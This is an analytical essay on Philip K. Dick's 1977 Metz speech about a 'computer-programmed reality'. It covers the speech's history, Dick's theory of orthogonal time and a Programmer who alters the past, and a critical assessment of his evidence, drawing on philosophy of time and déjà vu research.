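# Philip K. Dick's 1977 Metz speech on a programmed and reprogrammed reality

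## The Metz festival, the talk and its two versions

On 24 September 1977 the American science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick told a festival audience in Metz, in north-eastern France, that we are living in a "computer-programmed reality". He said that a fact in our past occasionally changes and we live through the same stretch of time again, noticing at most a brief feeling of déjà vu.

Readers now often treat the talk as an early statement of the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. The talk exists in two versions. The delivered speech, which survives on film and audio tape, is the shortened version Dick gave in Metz. The essay is the longer text he had prepared beforehand under the same title, "If You Find This World Bad, You Should See Some of the Others", which appeared in print from 1978 on. The sentence about a computer-programmed reality is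 in the film but not in the essay.

Dick was 48 and lived in Santa Ana, California. He had written more than thirty novels, including *The Man in the High Castle*, about a world in which Germany and Japan won the Second World War, which had won the Hugo Award, a leading prize in science fiction. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Dick, Philip K*, his major theme was the clash of two "levels of reality", one objective and the other a world of appearances that somebody or something imposes on the characters. He had been publishing fiction based on this idea for twenty-five years when he presented it at Metz.

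In the United States this had earned him little standing. In *Philip K. Dick. Metz, Sept. 77, Interview*, a conversation filmed the week of the festival, Dick told Breux and Luxereau that American publishers ranked science fiction with romances about nurses, and that an average science-fiction novel there sold 40,000 to 50,000 copies. In 1964, however, the French publisher OPTA had approached him with a plan to publish all his work, and he said the prospect of serious readers had pushed him to write more serious books. He thought the French liked him because, growing up in the university city of Berkeley, he had learned from Flaubert, Stendhal and Balzac how to build a novel. Dick had reason to be gracious to French interviewers, but the German writer Uwe Anton gives a similar account in the introduction to *So I Don't Write About Heroes* (Anton and Fuchs, 1996), another interview from Metz.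 He writes that critics in Western Europe were studying all of Dick's work well before American journals took an interest in him.

Dick had a series of visions in February and March 1974, and in 1977 he was still struggling to turn them into a novel he owed the publisher Bantam. He told Anton and Fuchs that the working title was *VALIS*, after an entity in the story whose full name is "vast active living intelligence system". By then he had written some 300,000 words of notes on the visions. The talk came out of the same material, and Dick interrupts the essay to describe the plot of the unfinished book.

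### From the invitation to the city hall

Philippe Hupp brought Dick to France. He was a student of English in Metz who reviewed science fiction and had translated Dick's novel *Time Out of Joint*. Hupp had founded the festival in 1976 with a grant from the city. On 23 February 1977 he invited Dick to be guest of honour at the second one, and Dick accepted on 17 March. In his reply, Dick proposed a fairly tame-sounding talk on how the imaginative side of science fiction relates to actual scientific theory.

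Hupp knew that Dick might not come. He recalled in the fan magazine PKD Otaku in 2017 that he had once gone to a series of science fiction talks in London where Dick was due to speak but never appeared. Dick's French publishers refused to support the invitation because they believed he would not come this time either. Hupp therefore flew to California in May to meet Dick. He also invited the novelist Roger Zelazny, who had written a book with Dick and whose presence might reassure him.

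The meeting went well. Dick had already recorded the speech on a tape dated 21 May, and he gave it to Hupp before they went out for an Italian lunch with two bottles of Bardolino. On 27 June he posted a copy of the text to his literary agent, Ralph Vicinanza, and said he hoped the audience would enjoy it. "Fortunately for me the French make no clear distinction between genius and madness," he added. The joke shows that Dick knew three months before the talk that it might sound mad.

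In September Hupp collected Dick and his companion, Joan Simpson, from Luxembourg airport. Hupp wrote in PKD Otaku that people in Metz "looked stunned" to see Dick, and that he was probably the only person who had believed Dick would turn up. The festival ran from 19 to 25 September. Other writers there included Harlan Ellison, John Brunner, Robert Sheckley and Harry Harrison, and the organisers showed *Star Wars*, which had no French version yet. Fans and journalists besieged Dick. Hupp recalled in Total Dick-Head's *Ashra and Cluster were at Metz with Phil Dick in 1977!* (2025) that the telephone in Dick's hotel room rang so persistently that he moved Dick to another room.

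On the eve of the talk, Dick told Anton and Fuchs that he would speak about orthogonal time, a supposed second kind of time at right angles to ordinary time, which runs from past to future. The essay has the same subject, so he evidently still meant to give the speech he had written in the spring. Then, late in the day, he was asked to cut about twenty minutes. The request is understandable, since the essay fills about twenty-six printed pages and would take well over an hour to read aloud, even before an interpreter repeated any of it in French. Dick made the cuts in a hurry.

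Dick spoke to a packed room in the city hall. The podcaster Eric Molinsky, whose programme *Imaginary Worlds* plays parts of the recording, describes him sitting down at a table with a microphone, in a silver shirt and a wide yellow and brown tie. Dick began by warning his listeners that his topic "may not exist at all". According to *Philip K. Dick, a landmark conference*, an article from CNRS Images, the French research organisation that keeps the film, he cheerfully concluded that he was therefore free to say whatever he liked about it. He then read on in a flat voice while an interpreter translated the talk into French.

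The interpreter's source text is uncertain. Dick told Zelazny afterwards that he guessed the cuts had left him and the interpreter with different versions. This is plausible because Hupp had had the full speech on tape since May and there was little time to translate a new version. If Dick was right, those listening in English and those listening in French heard different talks.

### Stunned listeners and arguing fans

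The best-known description of the audience comes from Ellison, who stayed away from the talk. He said that the people who had heard Dick "looked like they had been stunned by a ball peen hammer" and that they thought he was drunk or drugged. Lawrence Sutin printed the remark in *Divine Invasions* (1989), his biography of Dick. Ellison had been on bad terms with Dick since 1975 and was not a neutral witness to his behavior that week. Simpson told Sutin, in a passage that Total Dick-Head reprints, that Ellison thought Dick treated people badly by wandering off, getting lost and leaving others to look after him. Ellison and Dick also had what Simpson called a "huge debate" at Metz, and Simpson said Dick was superb in it, more dynamic than he had ever seen him.

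Sutin reports that Dick acquired some methamphetamine before he left California. This makes the listeners' suspicion that he was drunk or on drugs more plausible than it sounds, but it doesn't establish what state he was in on the day of the talk.

Zelazny's account is more useful because he talked to people who had just heard the speech. He wrote in his 1984 introduction to a book of interviews with Dick that he met fans all over the festival arguing heatedly about what the speech had meant. One was convinced that Dick intended to found and lead a new religion. Zelazny went to ask Dick what had happened, which suggests that he had not followed the talk himself, if he heard it at all. Dick said he wasn't sure, and offered the explanation about the cuts and the interpreter. Zelazny was amused that Dick had crossed the world to give a speech and everyone now had a different idea of what he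 had said. He said it was like being "in the middle of a Phil Dick story".

The translation doesn't explain all the confusion, because Brunner, an Englishman who needed no interpreter, was baffled too. About ten years later he wrote that he had never worked out how literally Dick meant his claims. He thought that either Dick's inventions had overwhelmed his reason, or Dick had decided to treat a lunatic world as a vicious joke and answer it in kind. Erik Davis, who helped edit Dick's private notes about his visions, later told Molinsky that the speech was "confused and rambling" and that the French met it with confusion and some rejection. Dick himself later wrote that it had made no sense.

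None of this seems to have spoiled the trip for him. He said afterwards that Metz was the first time he had been really happy.

### What Dick said and what he had written

Much of the delivered speech follows the essay, sometimes word for word. In both versions Dick says that he based *The Man in the High Castle* and a later novel, *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said*, on "fragmentary" and "residual" memories of a slave state, and claims to remember a different present life where other people claim to remember past ones. The openings have nothing in common. The speech begins with the warning that his topic might not exist, while the essay, as printed in *The Shifting Realities of Philip K. Dick* (1995), begins by thanking his hosts and comparing the ideas in a novelist's head to the clutter in a large purse.

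About 17 minutes into the edit of the film that the CNRS has put online, Dick says, "We are living in a computer-programmed reality," and adds that our only clue to it comes when "some variable is changed" and our reality alters. The essay has no such sentence, and this is the important difference between the two versions. In the essay, Dick writes of a Programmer, his name for God, who has changed a variable in the past, or "reprogrammed, as it were". He mentions an actual computer only as a comparison, saying that a scientist who operates one does not bias the results and that God might keep out of sight for a similar reason. Programming is also only one of the essay's metaphors for what God does. In others, God changes suits of clothes or plays chess.

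Accounts conflict on whether Dick said the famous sentence in the talk or while answering questions afterwards. The words that follow it on the recording are strong evidence that he said it in the talk. In the clip that Molinsky plays, Dick next says that "we would have the overwhelming impression that we are reliving the present", and then that he submits "these impressions are valid and significant". Both phrases appear in the essay, in the same order and almost the same wording, where Dick asks how anyone could notice a change in the past.

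One sentence in the essay looks like the source of the spoken one. Right after calling the impressions valid and significant, Dick writes that such a feeling is a clue that somewhere in the past "a variable was changed". The clue, the variable and the change all reappear in the film. When he shortened the text, Dick probably moved this thought earlier, condensed it and gave it a blunt new beginning. He also added the term "déjà vu", since the essay describes the sensation at length but never names it.

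Splicing could produce the same effect, since Molinsky's clip may join pieces that were further apart when Dick spoke, and the CNRS film is also edited. But Open Culture's *Philip K. Dick Theorizes The Matrix in 1977* (2014), which summarises the video, also puts the remark about déjà vu directly after the sentence. If the remark was an off-the-cuff answer, chance or editing must have put it at the one place in the prepared text where it fits.

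If the sentence does come from the talk, Dick chose stronger wording in the city hall than he had used in the essay that spring. The essay marks the programming as a figure of speech with "as it were", but in the talk he dropped that qualification and added the computer. He may only have wanted a quick way to say the same thing to an audience that was hearing every point through an interpreter.

### Print, radio and video

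The essay was first printed in French, in a 1977–78 yearbook of science fiction and fantasy that appeared in 1978. The Berkeley radio station KPFA apparently broadcast a recording of the delivered speech that same year. It broadcast the speech again in 1982, when Richard Wolinsky warned in the station's programme guide that Dick's monotone made the talk hard to follow. A German translation came out in 1986, but English speakers who heard the speech on the radio near Berkeley had no printed English text to compare it with until August 1991. The Philip K. Dick Society then published the English original as a 44-page issue of its newsletter, listed as number 27 in Fancyclopedia's *The Philip K. Dick Society Newsletter*. Four years later Sutin included it in the collection *The Shifting Realities of Philip K. Dick*, where most readers now find it.

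French television broadcast the speech, according to Anton and Fuchs, and the CNRS kept the footage, which is now in its public catalogue as CNRS Images' *Philip K. Dick, his lecture delivered in Metz*. By February 2014 the video was circulating online, where Open Culture presented it as a forecast of the film *The Matrix*. Most people who know the line about a computer-programmed reality got it from that video or from someone quoting it. The line does not appear in the 1995 book.

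## What Dick claimed: sideways time, a Programmer and a changed past

Dick set out the theory behind the changed variable in the essay. He had been thinking about orthogonal time for more than two years. According to The World Dick Made's *orthogonal time*, he speculated about it in a letter to Claudia Bush dated 13 February 1975.

### The retouched painting

Dick asks whether change could happen sideways as well as along the line we usually suppose it follows, from past through present to future. He first imagines God keeping universes in a closet like suits of clothes, with one in which Germany and Japan won the war and another in which Napoleon beat the British. Dick finds this absurd as it stands, so he amends it so that God tries on a suit, thinks better of it and swaps it for an improved one. The swaps produce a series of universes along an axis different from ordinary time. Dick calls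 this axis orthogonal or lateral time.

Dick illustrated the idea with a story about a painting. A rich patron of the arts has ordered his servants to hang a different masterpiece over the fireplace every day. Replacing yesterday's picture with today's is change along the linear axis. One day the servants have no new picture, so while their employer isn't looking they alter the old one, painting out a tree and adding a little girl. After dinner he sits down in front of it and is confused. It isn't yesterday's picture, but he feels he has seen it before, and he seems to remember a tree.

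The retouching stands for lateral change, in which the same picture is altered where it hangs rather than followed by a new one. If the picture represents a whole history, a brushstroke can change what happened in 1947 as easily as what happens today.

The comparison misleads in one respect, because the patron is outside the painting and the servants cannot change his memory. We are inside our world, so anyone who changed it would change our memories too. Dick makes this point with the suits of clothes. The inhabitants of the new suit would wrongly believe that they had always been as they now were, and they would have complete memories to support that belief.

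### Overlapping worlds and a game of chess

Dick also supposes that worlds can overlap like film transparencies. He suggests that some of us live more in a Universe One and others more in a Universe Two, even as we talk together. Two people who disagree about the world could then both be right, because their worlds would really differ. In his account, some of the overlapping worlds are fading out along the lateral axis, while others are becoming more real, or in his word more "actualized".

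Dick uses the overlap to solve a puzzle in the New Testament, where Jesus says that his kingdom is not of this world but also that it is within or among his listeners. In Dick's reading, the Kingdom of God is a real place at the far end of the lateral axis. Jesus taught his disciples how to cross to it, he says, and the secret was lost when the Romans crushed the movement. The Kingdom could arrive for people on one track and not for people on another: "So it comes and yet does not come." This reading is ingenious, but it lets living people learn to cross, which fits badly with the rest of the theory, where God alone decides which world they live in.

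Elsewhere Dick admits that he doesn't understand how one world out of many becomes the fully real one. Perhaps none does, he says, or perhaps enough people have to agree on it. He thinks it more likely that God, the Programmer, picks a world and "prints out" the choice, giving it substance.

Dick gives the Programmer an opponent, the "dark counterplayer." He takes the name from Joseph Campbell, the scholar of myth, who had developed an idea of the German ethnologist Leo Frobenius about unseen opposing forces in the history of cultures. The two players play chess, with our universe as the board. The counterplayer moves by setting up a situation that we experience as evil, such as a lie that prevails, or death and decay. The Programmer responds, and their clash produces a new world, with the old one as raw material.

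Dick claimed that each new world is better than the last, and better than anything else that could have come out of that exchange, though still not perfect. He argues that God would not swap a world for a worse one, just as a mechanic who works on a car does not damage it further and a novelist does not write a second draft to make the book worse. He concedes that God might in theory be evil or insane, but says he can't take the idea seriously. The improvement therefore rests entirely on an assumption about God's character, since a second time axis would not itself prevent the worlds from getting worse.

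The game is also one-sided. Dick says that the counterplayer is in some way blind and that the Programmer has laid down his reply before each move arrives, so that evil "has already lost even as it wins". If the outcome is guaranteed, it is hard to see why the game has to take so many rounds, with people suffering in each of them. It is also hard to see how there can be an opponent, because Dick says that there was nothing outside the Programmer he saw in his vision of March 1974, which would leave the Programmer with nobody to play against.

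### How the Programmer removed Nixon

Dick explains how God could change the past by borrowing from the medieval philosopher Avicenna, who wrote that God sees no past, present or future. Dick reasons that if all times are equally open to God, God can step into our past as easily as into our present, like a chess player who can move any piece on the board. If an event in 1970 displeases God, he can go back and change an earlier fact, a "reprogrammed variable", and history will run differently from then on.

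Dick gives one worked example, which he presents as autobiography. On Track A the United States was a police state. The civil rights and anti-Vietnam War movements had failed, Christianity was illegal, and Richard Nixon apparently stayed in power. Dick belonged to a secret Christian resistance, and he thinks he fell into a police trap and did not live past March 1974. The Programmer then changed at least one variable, which Dick never identifies, at an earlier date, "probably in the late forties". The effects of the change built up over decades and drove Nixon from office between March and August 1974. The result is Track B, the world in which Dick spoke at Metz.

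| | Late 1940s | 1960s | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track A | The variable has its old value | The protest movements fail | Nixon stays in power; Dick dies |
| Track B | The variable has its new value | The protest movements gain ground | Nixon resigns; Dick lives |

In this table, ordinary time runs from left to right and orthogonal time runs downwards. Track C would be another row. Dick says he crossed into it in February 1975, the month of his letter to Bush, and spent about six hours in a garden world where he saw the goddess Aphrodite standing by the sea. He claims that Track C will replace our world once the Programmer has changed the right variables in our past, and that we will then think we have always lived there.

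In Dick's account of the passage from Track A to Track B, the dates repeat but the events may differ. Once the variable has changed, everyone has to live through the following decades again. The Programmer sees the result at once because he is outside time, while everyone else has to go through it year by year. Much of the second pass may match the first exactly, and Dick thinks people sometimes feel déjà vu during those stretches.

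Normally they would notice nothing, because they have nothing to compare the second pass with. We know the past only from memory and the traces it has left in the present. In 1974 a person on Track B has newspapers, scars and recollections that all come from Track B's own 1950s and 1960s. The theory therefore has to allow an exception for Dick's memories of the police state. He does not explain how anyone could keep such memories, and writes, "It doesn't matter how, really."

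Dick also assumes that the same people exist on both tracks. He was about twenty when the variable changed, so he had already been born. But if a changed fact has ten years to spread its effects, many couples who met on Track A will never meet on Track B, and other children will be born in place of theirs. Those children live through the 1960s only once, and the Track A children they replace are erased from history. Dick mentions neither group, though a benevolent Programmer ought to care about that loss.

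### Branching worlds, eternal return and false gods

Dick's talk of worlds that "branched off" can be compared with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, proposed by the physicist Hugh Everett in 1957. On that view, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch. Nobody chooses between the branches, and none replaces another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel* separates scenarios with two dimensions of time, such as Jack Meiland's (1974), from those with parallel universes that each have their own spacetime, such as David Deutsch and Michael Lockwood's (1994). Dick's account belongs with Meiland's, despite the branching, because it requires one history to replace another.

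The possible worlds of philosophy are even less like what Dick describes. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, so saying that Nixon survives Watergate in one of them means only that he might have survived it. Dick claims that Nixon did survive it and that this later stopped being true. *The Logic of Past-Alteration*, a philosophy paper in Oxford University's online repository, distinguishes imagining a different past, which requires only another possible world, from changing the past in the full sense, which would require somebody to make it different from how it used to be in the same world.

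Dick wonders whether we live in an endlessly repeated present, like the hands of a great clock going round the same dial. This sounds like Friedrich Nietzsche's eternal return, the idea that everything that happens will happen again in the same order, forever. The philosopher Heath Massey compares the two in "Untimely Speculations" (2011). He argues that people who could imagine or even perceive Dick's alternate presents would resemble those who can affirm the eternal return. Both, he says, would be "virtually superhuman", able to resist the passage of time.

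Massey compares two kinds of people, and the comparison has little to do with time itself. In Nietzsche's eternal return every round is identical, whereas Dick's Programmer starts a new round to change something. Even the people are not very alike. Someone who affirms the eternal return wants nothing to be different, while the secret Christians of Track A were trying to bring down their world.

Dick calls Track A a "black iron prison", a phrase that recalls Gnosticism, a group of religious movements from the first centuries AD. Many Gnostics taught that a lesser god had made the material world out of ignorance or malice, and that people escape from it by learning the truth. Dick's Programmer also makes worlds and hides from those who live in them, but he is on their side. The counterplayer fills the role of the Gnostics' lesser god, and is blind, as that god is in some Gnostic texts. While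 the Gnostics valued knowledge as the way out, Dick expects people in the better world to forget the old one, and quotes God's promise in Isaiah that "the memory of the former things will not enter the mind". The essay closes with his worry that he may have done wrong by urging his readers to remember.

A closer parallel comes from nineteenth-century Hasidic Judaism. Lebens and Goldschmidt (2017), in *The Promise of a New Past*, describe how Rabbi Tzadok HaKohen taught that God will one day erase the sins of the penitent from history, so that they never took place. His teacher, Mordechai Yosef Leiner, apparently went further and expected that one day nothing bad will ever have happened. Some scholars think Leiner meant only that people will perceive the past differently. If he meant it literally, his God changes the past as Dick's Programmer does, but goes on to remove everything bad from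 it.

A good God might be expected to prevent evil in the first place, rather than repair the past afterwards. Dick's explanation is that God has an opponent. *Hyper-Past Evils* (Goldschmidt and Lebens, 2020) suggests instead that repairing the past lets God give people free will and still ensure that, in the end, they will never have misused it.

### Can a world stop having existed?

Dick expected the objection that change outside ordinary time makes no sense, and he answered it by attacking the Christian idea of eternity as a state outside time. If anything happens in eternity, he argued, there is change and therefore time, so it is not eternity. If nothing happens, it does not even last long and is more like a geometric point. He called his own theory at least "intellectually less nonsensical than the concept of eternity". Even if he was right, that would not show that his theory makes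 sense.

The argument also conflicts with Dick's account of the Programmer, who is supposed to be outside time and yet tries out a world, changes his mind and answers his opponent's moves. By Dick's own rule, "No time, no change", he could do none of this. The chessboard comparison suggests a way to resolve the contradiction. A chess player is outside the board and sees all of it at once, but he still makes his moves one after another, in time. The Programmer could likewise be outside our time but act in orthogonal time. Dick would then have to give up the timeless God he took from Avicenna.

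Dick is less clear about what becomes of Track A. He writes that an intervention "abolished" it, but he also describes worlds lying on top of one another. Open Culture's *Hear Philip K. Dick's Famous Metz Speech* takes him to mean that the police states exist now, out of our sight.

Philosophers use the word "hypertime" for a second time dimension in which history itself can change, so an event has two dates, one in each dimension. There is a police state at (1974, Track A) but not at (1974, Track B). These are different points, so there is no contradiction, just as a road can be wet at one end and dry at the other. On Track B the sentence "there was a police state here" is false, but there *hyper-was* one, in the tense that Lebens and Goldschmidt use for whatever lies further back in hypertime. Track A was real for the people who lived in it, and it is real for the Programmer, who can see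 both tracks. But it is not part of the history of Track B, where Dick was writing, so when he insists that tyranny "did happen here", he is using the ordinary past tense for something further back in hypertime.

A contributor to the online magazine Berfrois argues that even a second time dimension would not let anyone change the past. For example, whatever the Programmer does at Track B, the police state remains at (1974, Track A). He has added a better history further along the lateral axis without undoing the worse one.

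*The Logic of Past-Alteration* offers an account that needs only one dimension of time. Standard tense logic, which the philosopher Arthur Prior developed in the 1950s and 1960s, includes the theorem that whatever is the case will always have been the case. This is written φ → GPφ, where P means "it has at some time been the case that" and G means "it will always be the case that". Dick's theory breaks this rule because Track A is a police state, but one day it will be true that there never was one.

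The theorem depends on treating "earlier than" and "later than" as a single relation read in opposite directions. The paper replaces this with two separate relations, so 1977 on Track B can be later than 1974 on Track A even though 1974 on Track A is not earlier than 1977 on Track B. Our world is in the future of the people in the police state, but their world is not in our past. This is consistent and very close to what Dick describes, but it does not follow that time has such a shape, or even that it could.

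If Dick keeps his second time axis, he may need a third. People usually add a time axis because they think history cannot change without a further dimension to change in. If things also change along the new axis, the same reasoning calls for another, and so on without end. Lebens and Goldschmidt report that C. D. Broad, J. J. C. Smart and D. C. Williams feared this regress, while the writer John William Dunne accepted an infinite series of times. Bradford Skow finds both a single hypertime and an infinite series "ridiculous", and considers the series no more absurd.

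Dick plainly wants the Programmer to have abolished Track A, since he praises the Programmer for an "unthreading of evil". For Track A to have been real and to be real no longer, some "now" has to move along the lateral axis, and that movement is a change that seems to require a third axis. Two axes would be enough if the tracks only had a fixed order, with Track B further along than Track A, much as 1974 is further along than 1947. But Track A would then remain in place with its prisoners in it, and the Programmer would not have abolished it.

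Lebens and Goldschmidt run into the same difficulty and ask what consolation there is in moving an evil to the hyper-past. They consider a solution in which God, acting from outside time, deletes the evil from every level of an infinite series of times at once. But they note that if God had done this, the evil should already be gone, and we still see it. Dick's theory can account for the evil we see because his Programmer works in stages, but it doesn't help the prisoners of Track A.

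## The evidence Dick offered and how far it goes

If the Programmer had abolished the police state, no newspapers or prisons from it would remain, so Dick had to look for evidence in people's minds. He offered everyday experiences such as déjà vu, his own memories, two of his novels and a conversation with a reader.

### Déjà vu and the light switch

In the essay, Dick imagines someone reaching for a bathroom light switch that has always been somewhere else, or for an air vent that the car does not have. He takes the movement to be a reflex left over from "a previous present". But a habit from a previous house or car would produce the same movement. The example would be more interesting if someone kept reaching for a switch in a place where he had never used one, but Dick reports no such case.

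He relies more on déjà vu. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People sometimes have an overwhelming impression that they are living through the present moment for a second time.
2. This impression is correct.
3. They did not live through the moment earlier in their lives, so they must have lived through it in an earlier version of the present.
4. The present runs a second time only if someone has changed a variable in the past.
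5. Therefore, someone has changed a variable in the past.

Dick "submits" that the impression is correct but gives no reason to think so. The link between a repeated present and a changed variable comes from his theory of the Programmer, so the argument can't persuade anyone who doubts that theory.

Dick also calls déjà vu a "clue", which suggests a more modest argument that déjà vu may make reprogramming somewhat more probable without proving it. But an experience supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

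For example, imagine 1,000 worlds, in 10 of which a Programmer has changed the past. If we know nothing else, the chance that ours is one of the 10 is 1%. Now suppose that people feel déjà vu in nine in ten worlds of each kind, or 9 of the changed worlds and 891 of the 990 unchanged ones. Of the 900 worlds with déjà vu, 9 are changed, so the chance is still 1%. If people felt déjà vu in only 99 of the unchanged worlds, the chance would rise to 9 in 108, or about 8%.

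The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which in this case says:

odds after = odds before × P(déjà vu if reprogrammed) / P(déjà vu if not reprogrammed)

So the strength of Dick's clue depends on how often people would feel déjà vu if nobody had changed the past.

### What memory researchers have found

Most people have had déjà vu. *Non-ictal, interictal and ictal déjà vu* (Hadzic and Andersson, 2024) pooled ten studies and estimated that 74% of healthy people experience it (95% confidence interval 67% to 79%), though results differed widely between studies. *A 25-year cohort study of the prevalence of deja vu, jamais vu* (Artemieva, Suleimanov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,860 medical students in Moscow between 2001 and 2025. The share who reported déjà vu rose from 82% in the first years to 98.5% by 2015 and stayed there. Medical students aren't typical of the population, and the rise may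 only mean that more of them knew the term.

The details of reported déjà vu fit Dick's theory poorly. In his account of Nixon's fall, everyone relived almost thirty years. But Hadzic and Andersson include an Italian survey of 542 people in which two-thirds said the feeling lasted a few seconds. Dick describes people hearing and saying exactly the same words again. In the Italian questionnaire, printed in *Validation Study of Italian Version of Inventory for Déjà Vu Experiences Assessment*, only 12.4% said déjà vu usually felt like an exact repetition. To explain the feeling, 65.3% chose unconscious memories, 5.8% reincarnation and 5.1% something paranormal.

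The psychologist Anne Cleary has tested a version of the majority's explanation, in which a new place can feel familiar because it resembles one the person has seen but can't recall. Schwartz and Cleary (2025), in *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited*, describe how participants visited a series of scenes in virtual reality, such as a bowling alley. They then visited new scenes, some of which had the same layout as an earlier one. A church, for example, might be laid out like the bowling alley. When people failed to recall the earlier scene, they reported déjà vu more often in the matching scenes than in the others.

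In *Piquing Curiosity*, a 2023 replication, participants who could not recall an earlier scene reported déjà vu on 31% of trials when the layouts matched and on 26% when they did not. The difference is small, so similar layouts explain only a few of the reports. Schwartz and Cleary attribute the rest to causes that the experimenters did not control.

Urquhart and O'Connor (2014), in *The awareness of novelty for strangely familiar words*, found a larger difference using word lists. They made certain words feel familiar to 30 participants who had not studied them. When participants could tell that such a word was new, they reported déjà vu about 25% of the time, against a baseline of about 10%. The researchers warn that some participants may have been giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

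Doctors have also induced déjà vu by electrically stimulating the brains of epilepsy patients. Hadzic and Andersson report that about 22% of people with epilepsy feel déjà vu during seizures, but they do not think it is the same experience that healthy people have.

If people who feel déjà vu were really reliving a moment, we might expect some of them to know what happens next. Cleary and Alexander Claxton tested this in *Déjà Vu* (2018). Participants watched video tours of virtual places, then new tours, half of which followed the same path through the same layout as an earlier one. Each new tour stopped just before a turn, and participants had to predict its direction. Those who felt déjà vu but could not recall the earlier tour did no better than chance, although they felt strongly that they knew the answer.

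In a later experiment that Schwartz and Cleary describe, the tour continued around the corner. People experiencing déjà vu then tended to think the tour had gone just as they expected. Someone who trusted that feeling could easily conclude he had lived through the moment before.

Dick never said that people in déjà vu can predict anything, so these results do not refute him. But they show that ordinary memory can produce déjà vu, and even the conviction of having known what was coming. In the example above, people would probably feel déjà vu in most of the worlds that were never reprogrammed, so feeling it barely changes the probability of reprogramming.

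### The memories of 1974

Dick's own memories are more specific than déjà vu. He writes that in late February 1974 he was given sodium pentothal, an anaesthetic, to have impacted wisdom teeth removed. At home later that day, with the drug still affecting him, he remembered the police state in a single flash. He rejected the memory, though he felt it was authentic. In mid-March the memories returned in full, and for almost two weeks he could not shake the feeling that he had to keep every reference to Christ secret.

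Erik Davis's *Philip K. Dick's Divine Interference* (Techgnosis, 1996) includes details that the essay leaves out. A young woman came to the door that day with painkillers for Dick, wearing a gold fish necklace, and told him that early Christians had used the sign. In the visions that followed, Dick received information from a pink beam of light, saw ancient Rome appear in place of California, and felt that he was in telepathic contact with a first-century Christian named Thomas.

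Dick calls the ban on Christianity "a decisive clue" to what Track A was like. But his memory of having been a secret Christian came just after he had heard about a sign of the early Christians while an anaesthetic was wearing off, and this is a much more likely source for the memory than Track A.

One of the visions concerned something other people could check. According to Techgnosis, the pink light told Dick that his son Christopher was about to die, and a doctor then found a potentially fatal hernia. If it happened that way, it is remarkable, but it would suggest that Dick had a hidden source of information, not that anyone had changed the past. Nobody can check his memories of Track A, because everything in them is supposed to have stopped being true.

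The remaining evidence is Dick's feeling that the memories were authentic. Schwartz and Cleary describe an experiment in which people studied a list of words and then saw made-up words that resembled some of them to varying degrees. The more familiar a made-up word felt, the more often people believed they could recall a detail connected with the original word, even though they could not. Misremembering a detail about a word list is a smaller error than misremembering a lifetime in a police state would be, but the experiment shows that people can feel they are remembering when they are not.

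Dick was also an unreliable witness in other matters. The critic Darko Suvin, who corresponded with him in the 1970s, recalls in *Goodbye and Hello* (Suvin, 2015) that Dick spoke of staying at a hotel in Munich, a city he had apparently never visited. In 1974, the year of the visions, Dick wrote letters to the FBI denouncing Suvin and two other critics as agents of a Communist committee called Lem. Lem was in fact one man, the Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem. Suvin had reason to resent the letters, but he says he has forgiven Dick and attributes them to panic.

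### Two novels and a visitor

Dick asked his readers to treat *The Man in the High Castle* and *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said* as memoirs of the abolished world. But the two books describe different versions of the United States. In the first, Germany and Japan have divided the country between them. In the second, set in 1988, it is a home-grown police state that reveres Nixon as the "Second Only Begotten Son of God". A change in the late 1940s also seems too late to have prevented an Axis victory.

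Dick wrote *Flow My Tears* in 1970, and it came out in February 1974, the month of his dental operation. When he began to remember a police state, he had just published a novel about one, which may have shaped the memories. Dick noticed the coincidence but suggested a different explanation, that the memories may have had to stay buried until he had published the story in the sincere belief that it was fiction.

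His most ingenious evidence is an inconsistency in the novel. Early on, the law allows a black couple only one child. Near the end, a black man at a petrol station proudly shows a police general photographs of his three children. Dick concludes that the general has slipped into a better world without noticing. Dick could also have produced the inconsistency by forgetting his own rule. Suvin considers the novel "broken-backed" and its main plot turns arbitrary.

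An American of Dick's generation could also have written about police states without any memory of Track A. Dick had lived through the rise of Hitler, Senator McCarthy's hunt for Communists and the Nixon presidency. Suvin sees all three men in the dictator of *Radio Free Albemuth*, the novel Dick wrote in 1976 as his first full attempt to turn the visions into fiction.

A visit from a woman he does not name persuaded Dick to speak publicly. She had read all his novels, more than thirty of them, and many of his stories, and she drove 400 miles to see him. After they had cautiously questioned each other for three weeks, she told him that people live in several superimposed worlds and that he had been involved with one that no longer existed. Dick says she reached this conclusion "independently", but she reached it by reading his books, which he also offers as evidence, so her testimony adds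 very little.

Dick thought the visit also confirmed a prediction. Three years earlier he had reasoned that, if his memories were authentic, somebody who had worked out the truth from his books would eventually contact him. But a writer with thirty novels about false realities could expect a visit from a reader who believed them, whether or not they were true. She also knew such a scene from *The Man in the High Castle*, where a woman comes to a novelist's door to tell him his book is true.

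A better witness would have been someone who had never read Dick and who wrote down her memories of Track A before hearing his version. If her account had matched his on details neither could have guessed, such as the date of a police raid, the match would have been hard to explain away.

### A theory that fits everything

Dick's theory has a deeper problem with evidence. If the inhabitants of a changed world have complete memories to match it, they have no memories of the old world that could cause déjà vu or come back under anaesthetic. Dick also allows for "vestiges of memory", but he never says when they survive or in whom. His theory therefore fits whether or not anyone remembers another world, so neither result is evidence for it.

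He could have avoided this by making a specific prediction. For example, he might have said that everyone alive when the variable changed would feel déjà vu in the same week. Most such predictions would have failed, but a successful one would have been some evidence for his claim.

Dick's premise that any replaced world must have been worse than ours makes the problem harder to see. It leads him to ask his audience only whether they remember a worse Earth, with prisons and ubiquitous police, and many people in 1977 had nightmares of that kind for ordinary reasons. Dick also remembered a kinder world, the garden in Track C, but he assigned it to the future, so it didn't count as the counterexample it would seem to be. Because he places bad memories in past worlds and good ones in future worlds, no memory can show that things have got worse.

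It isn't clear that worlds can be ranked this way. Dick points out that the Japanese hero of *The Man in the High Castle* briefly visits our world and finds it worse than his own, whereas a Jew would find it infinitely better. Dick would no doubt say that the Programmer judges by freedom and love rather than by what suits one person. But he also wonders whether the garden is a home we lost thousands of years ago. If it is, a worse world has replaced a better one at least once, and Dick would have to explain how the Programmer let that happen.

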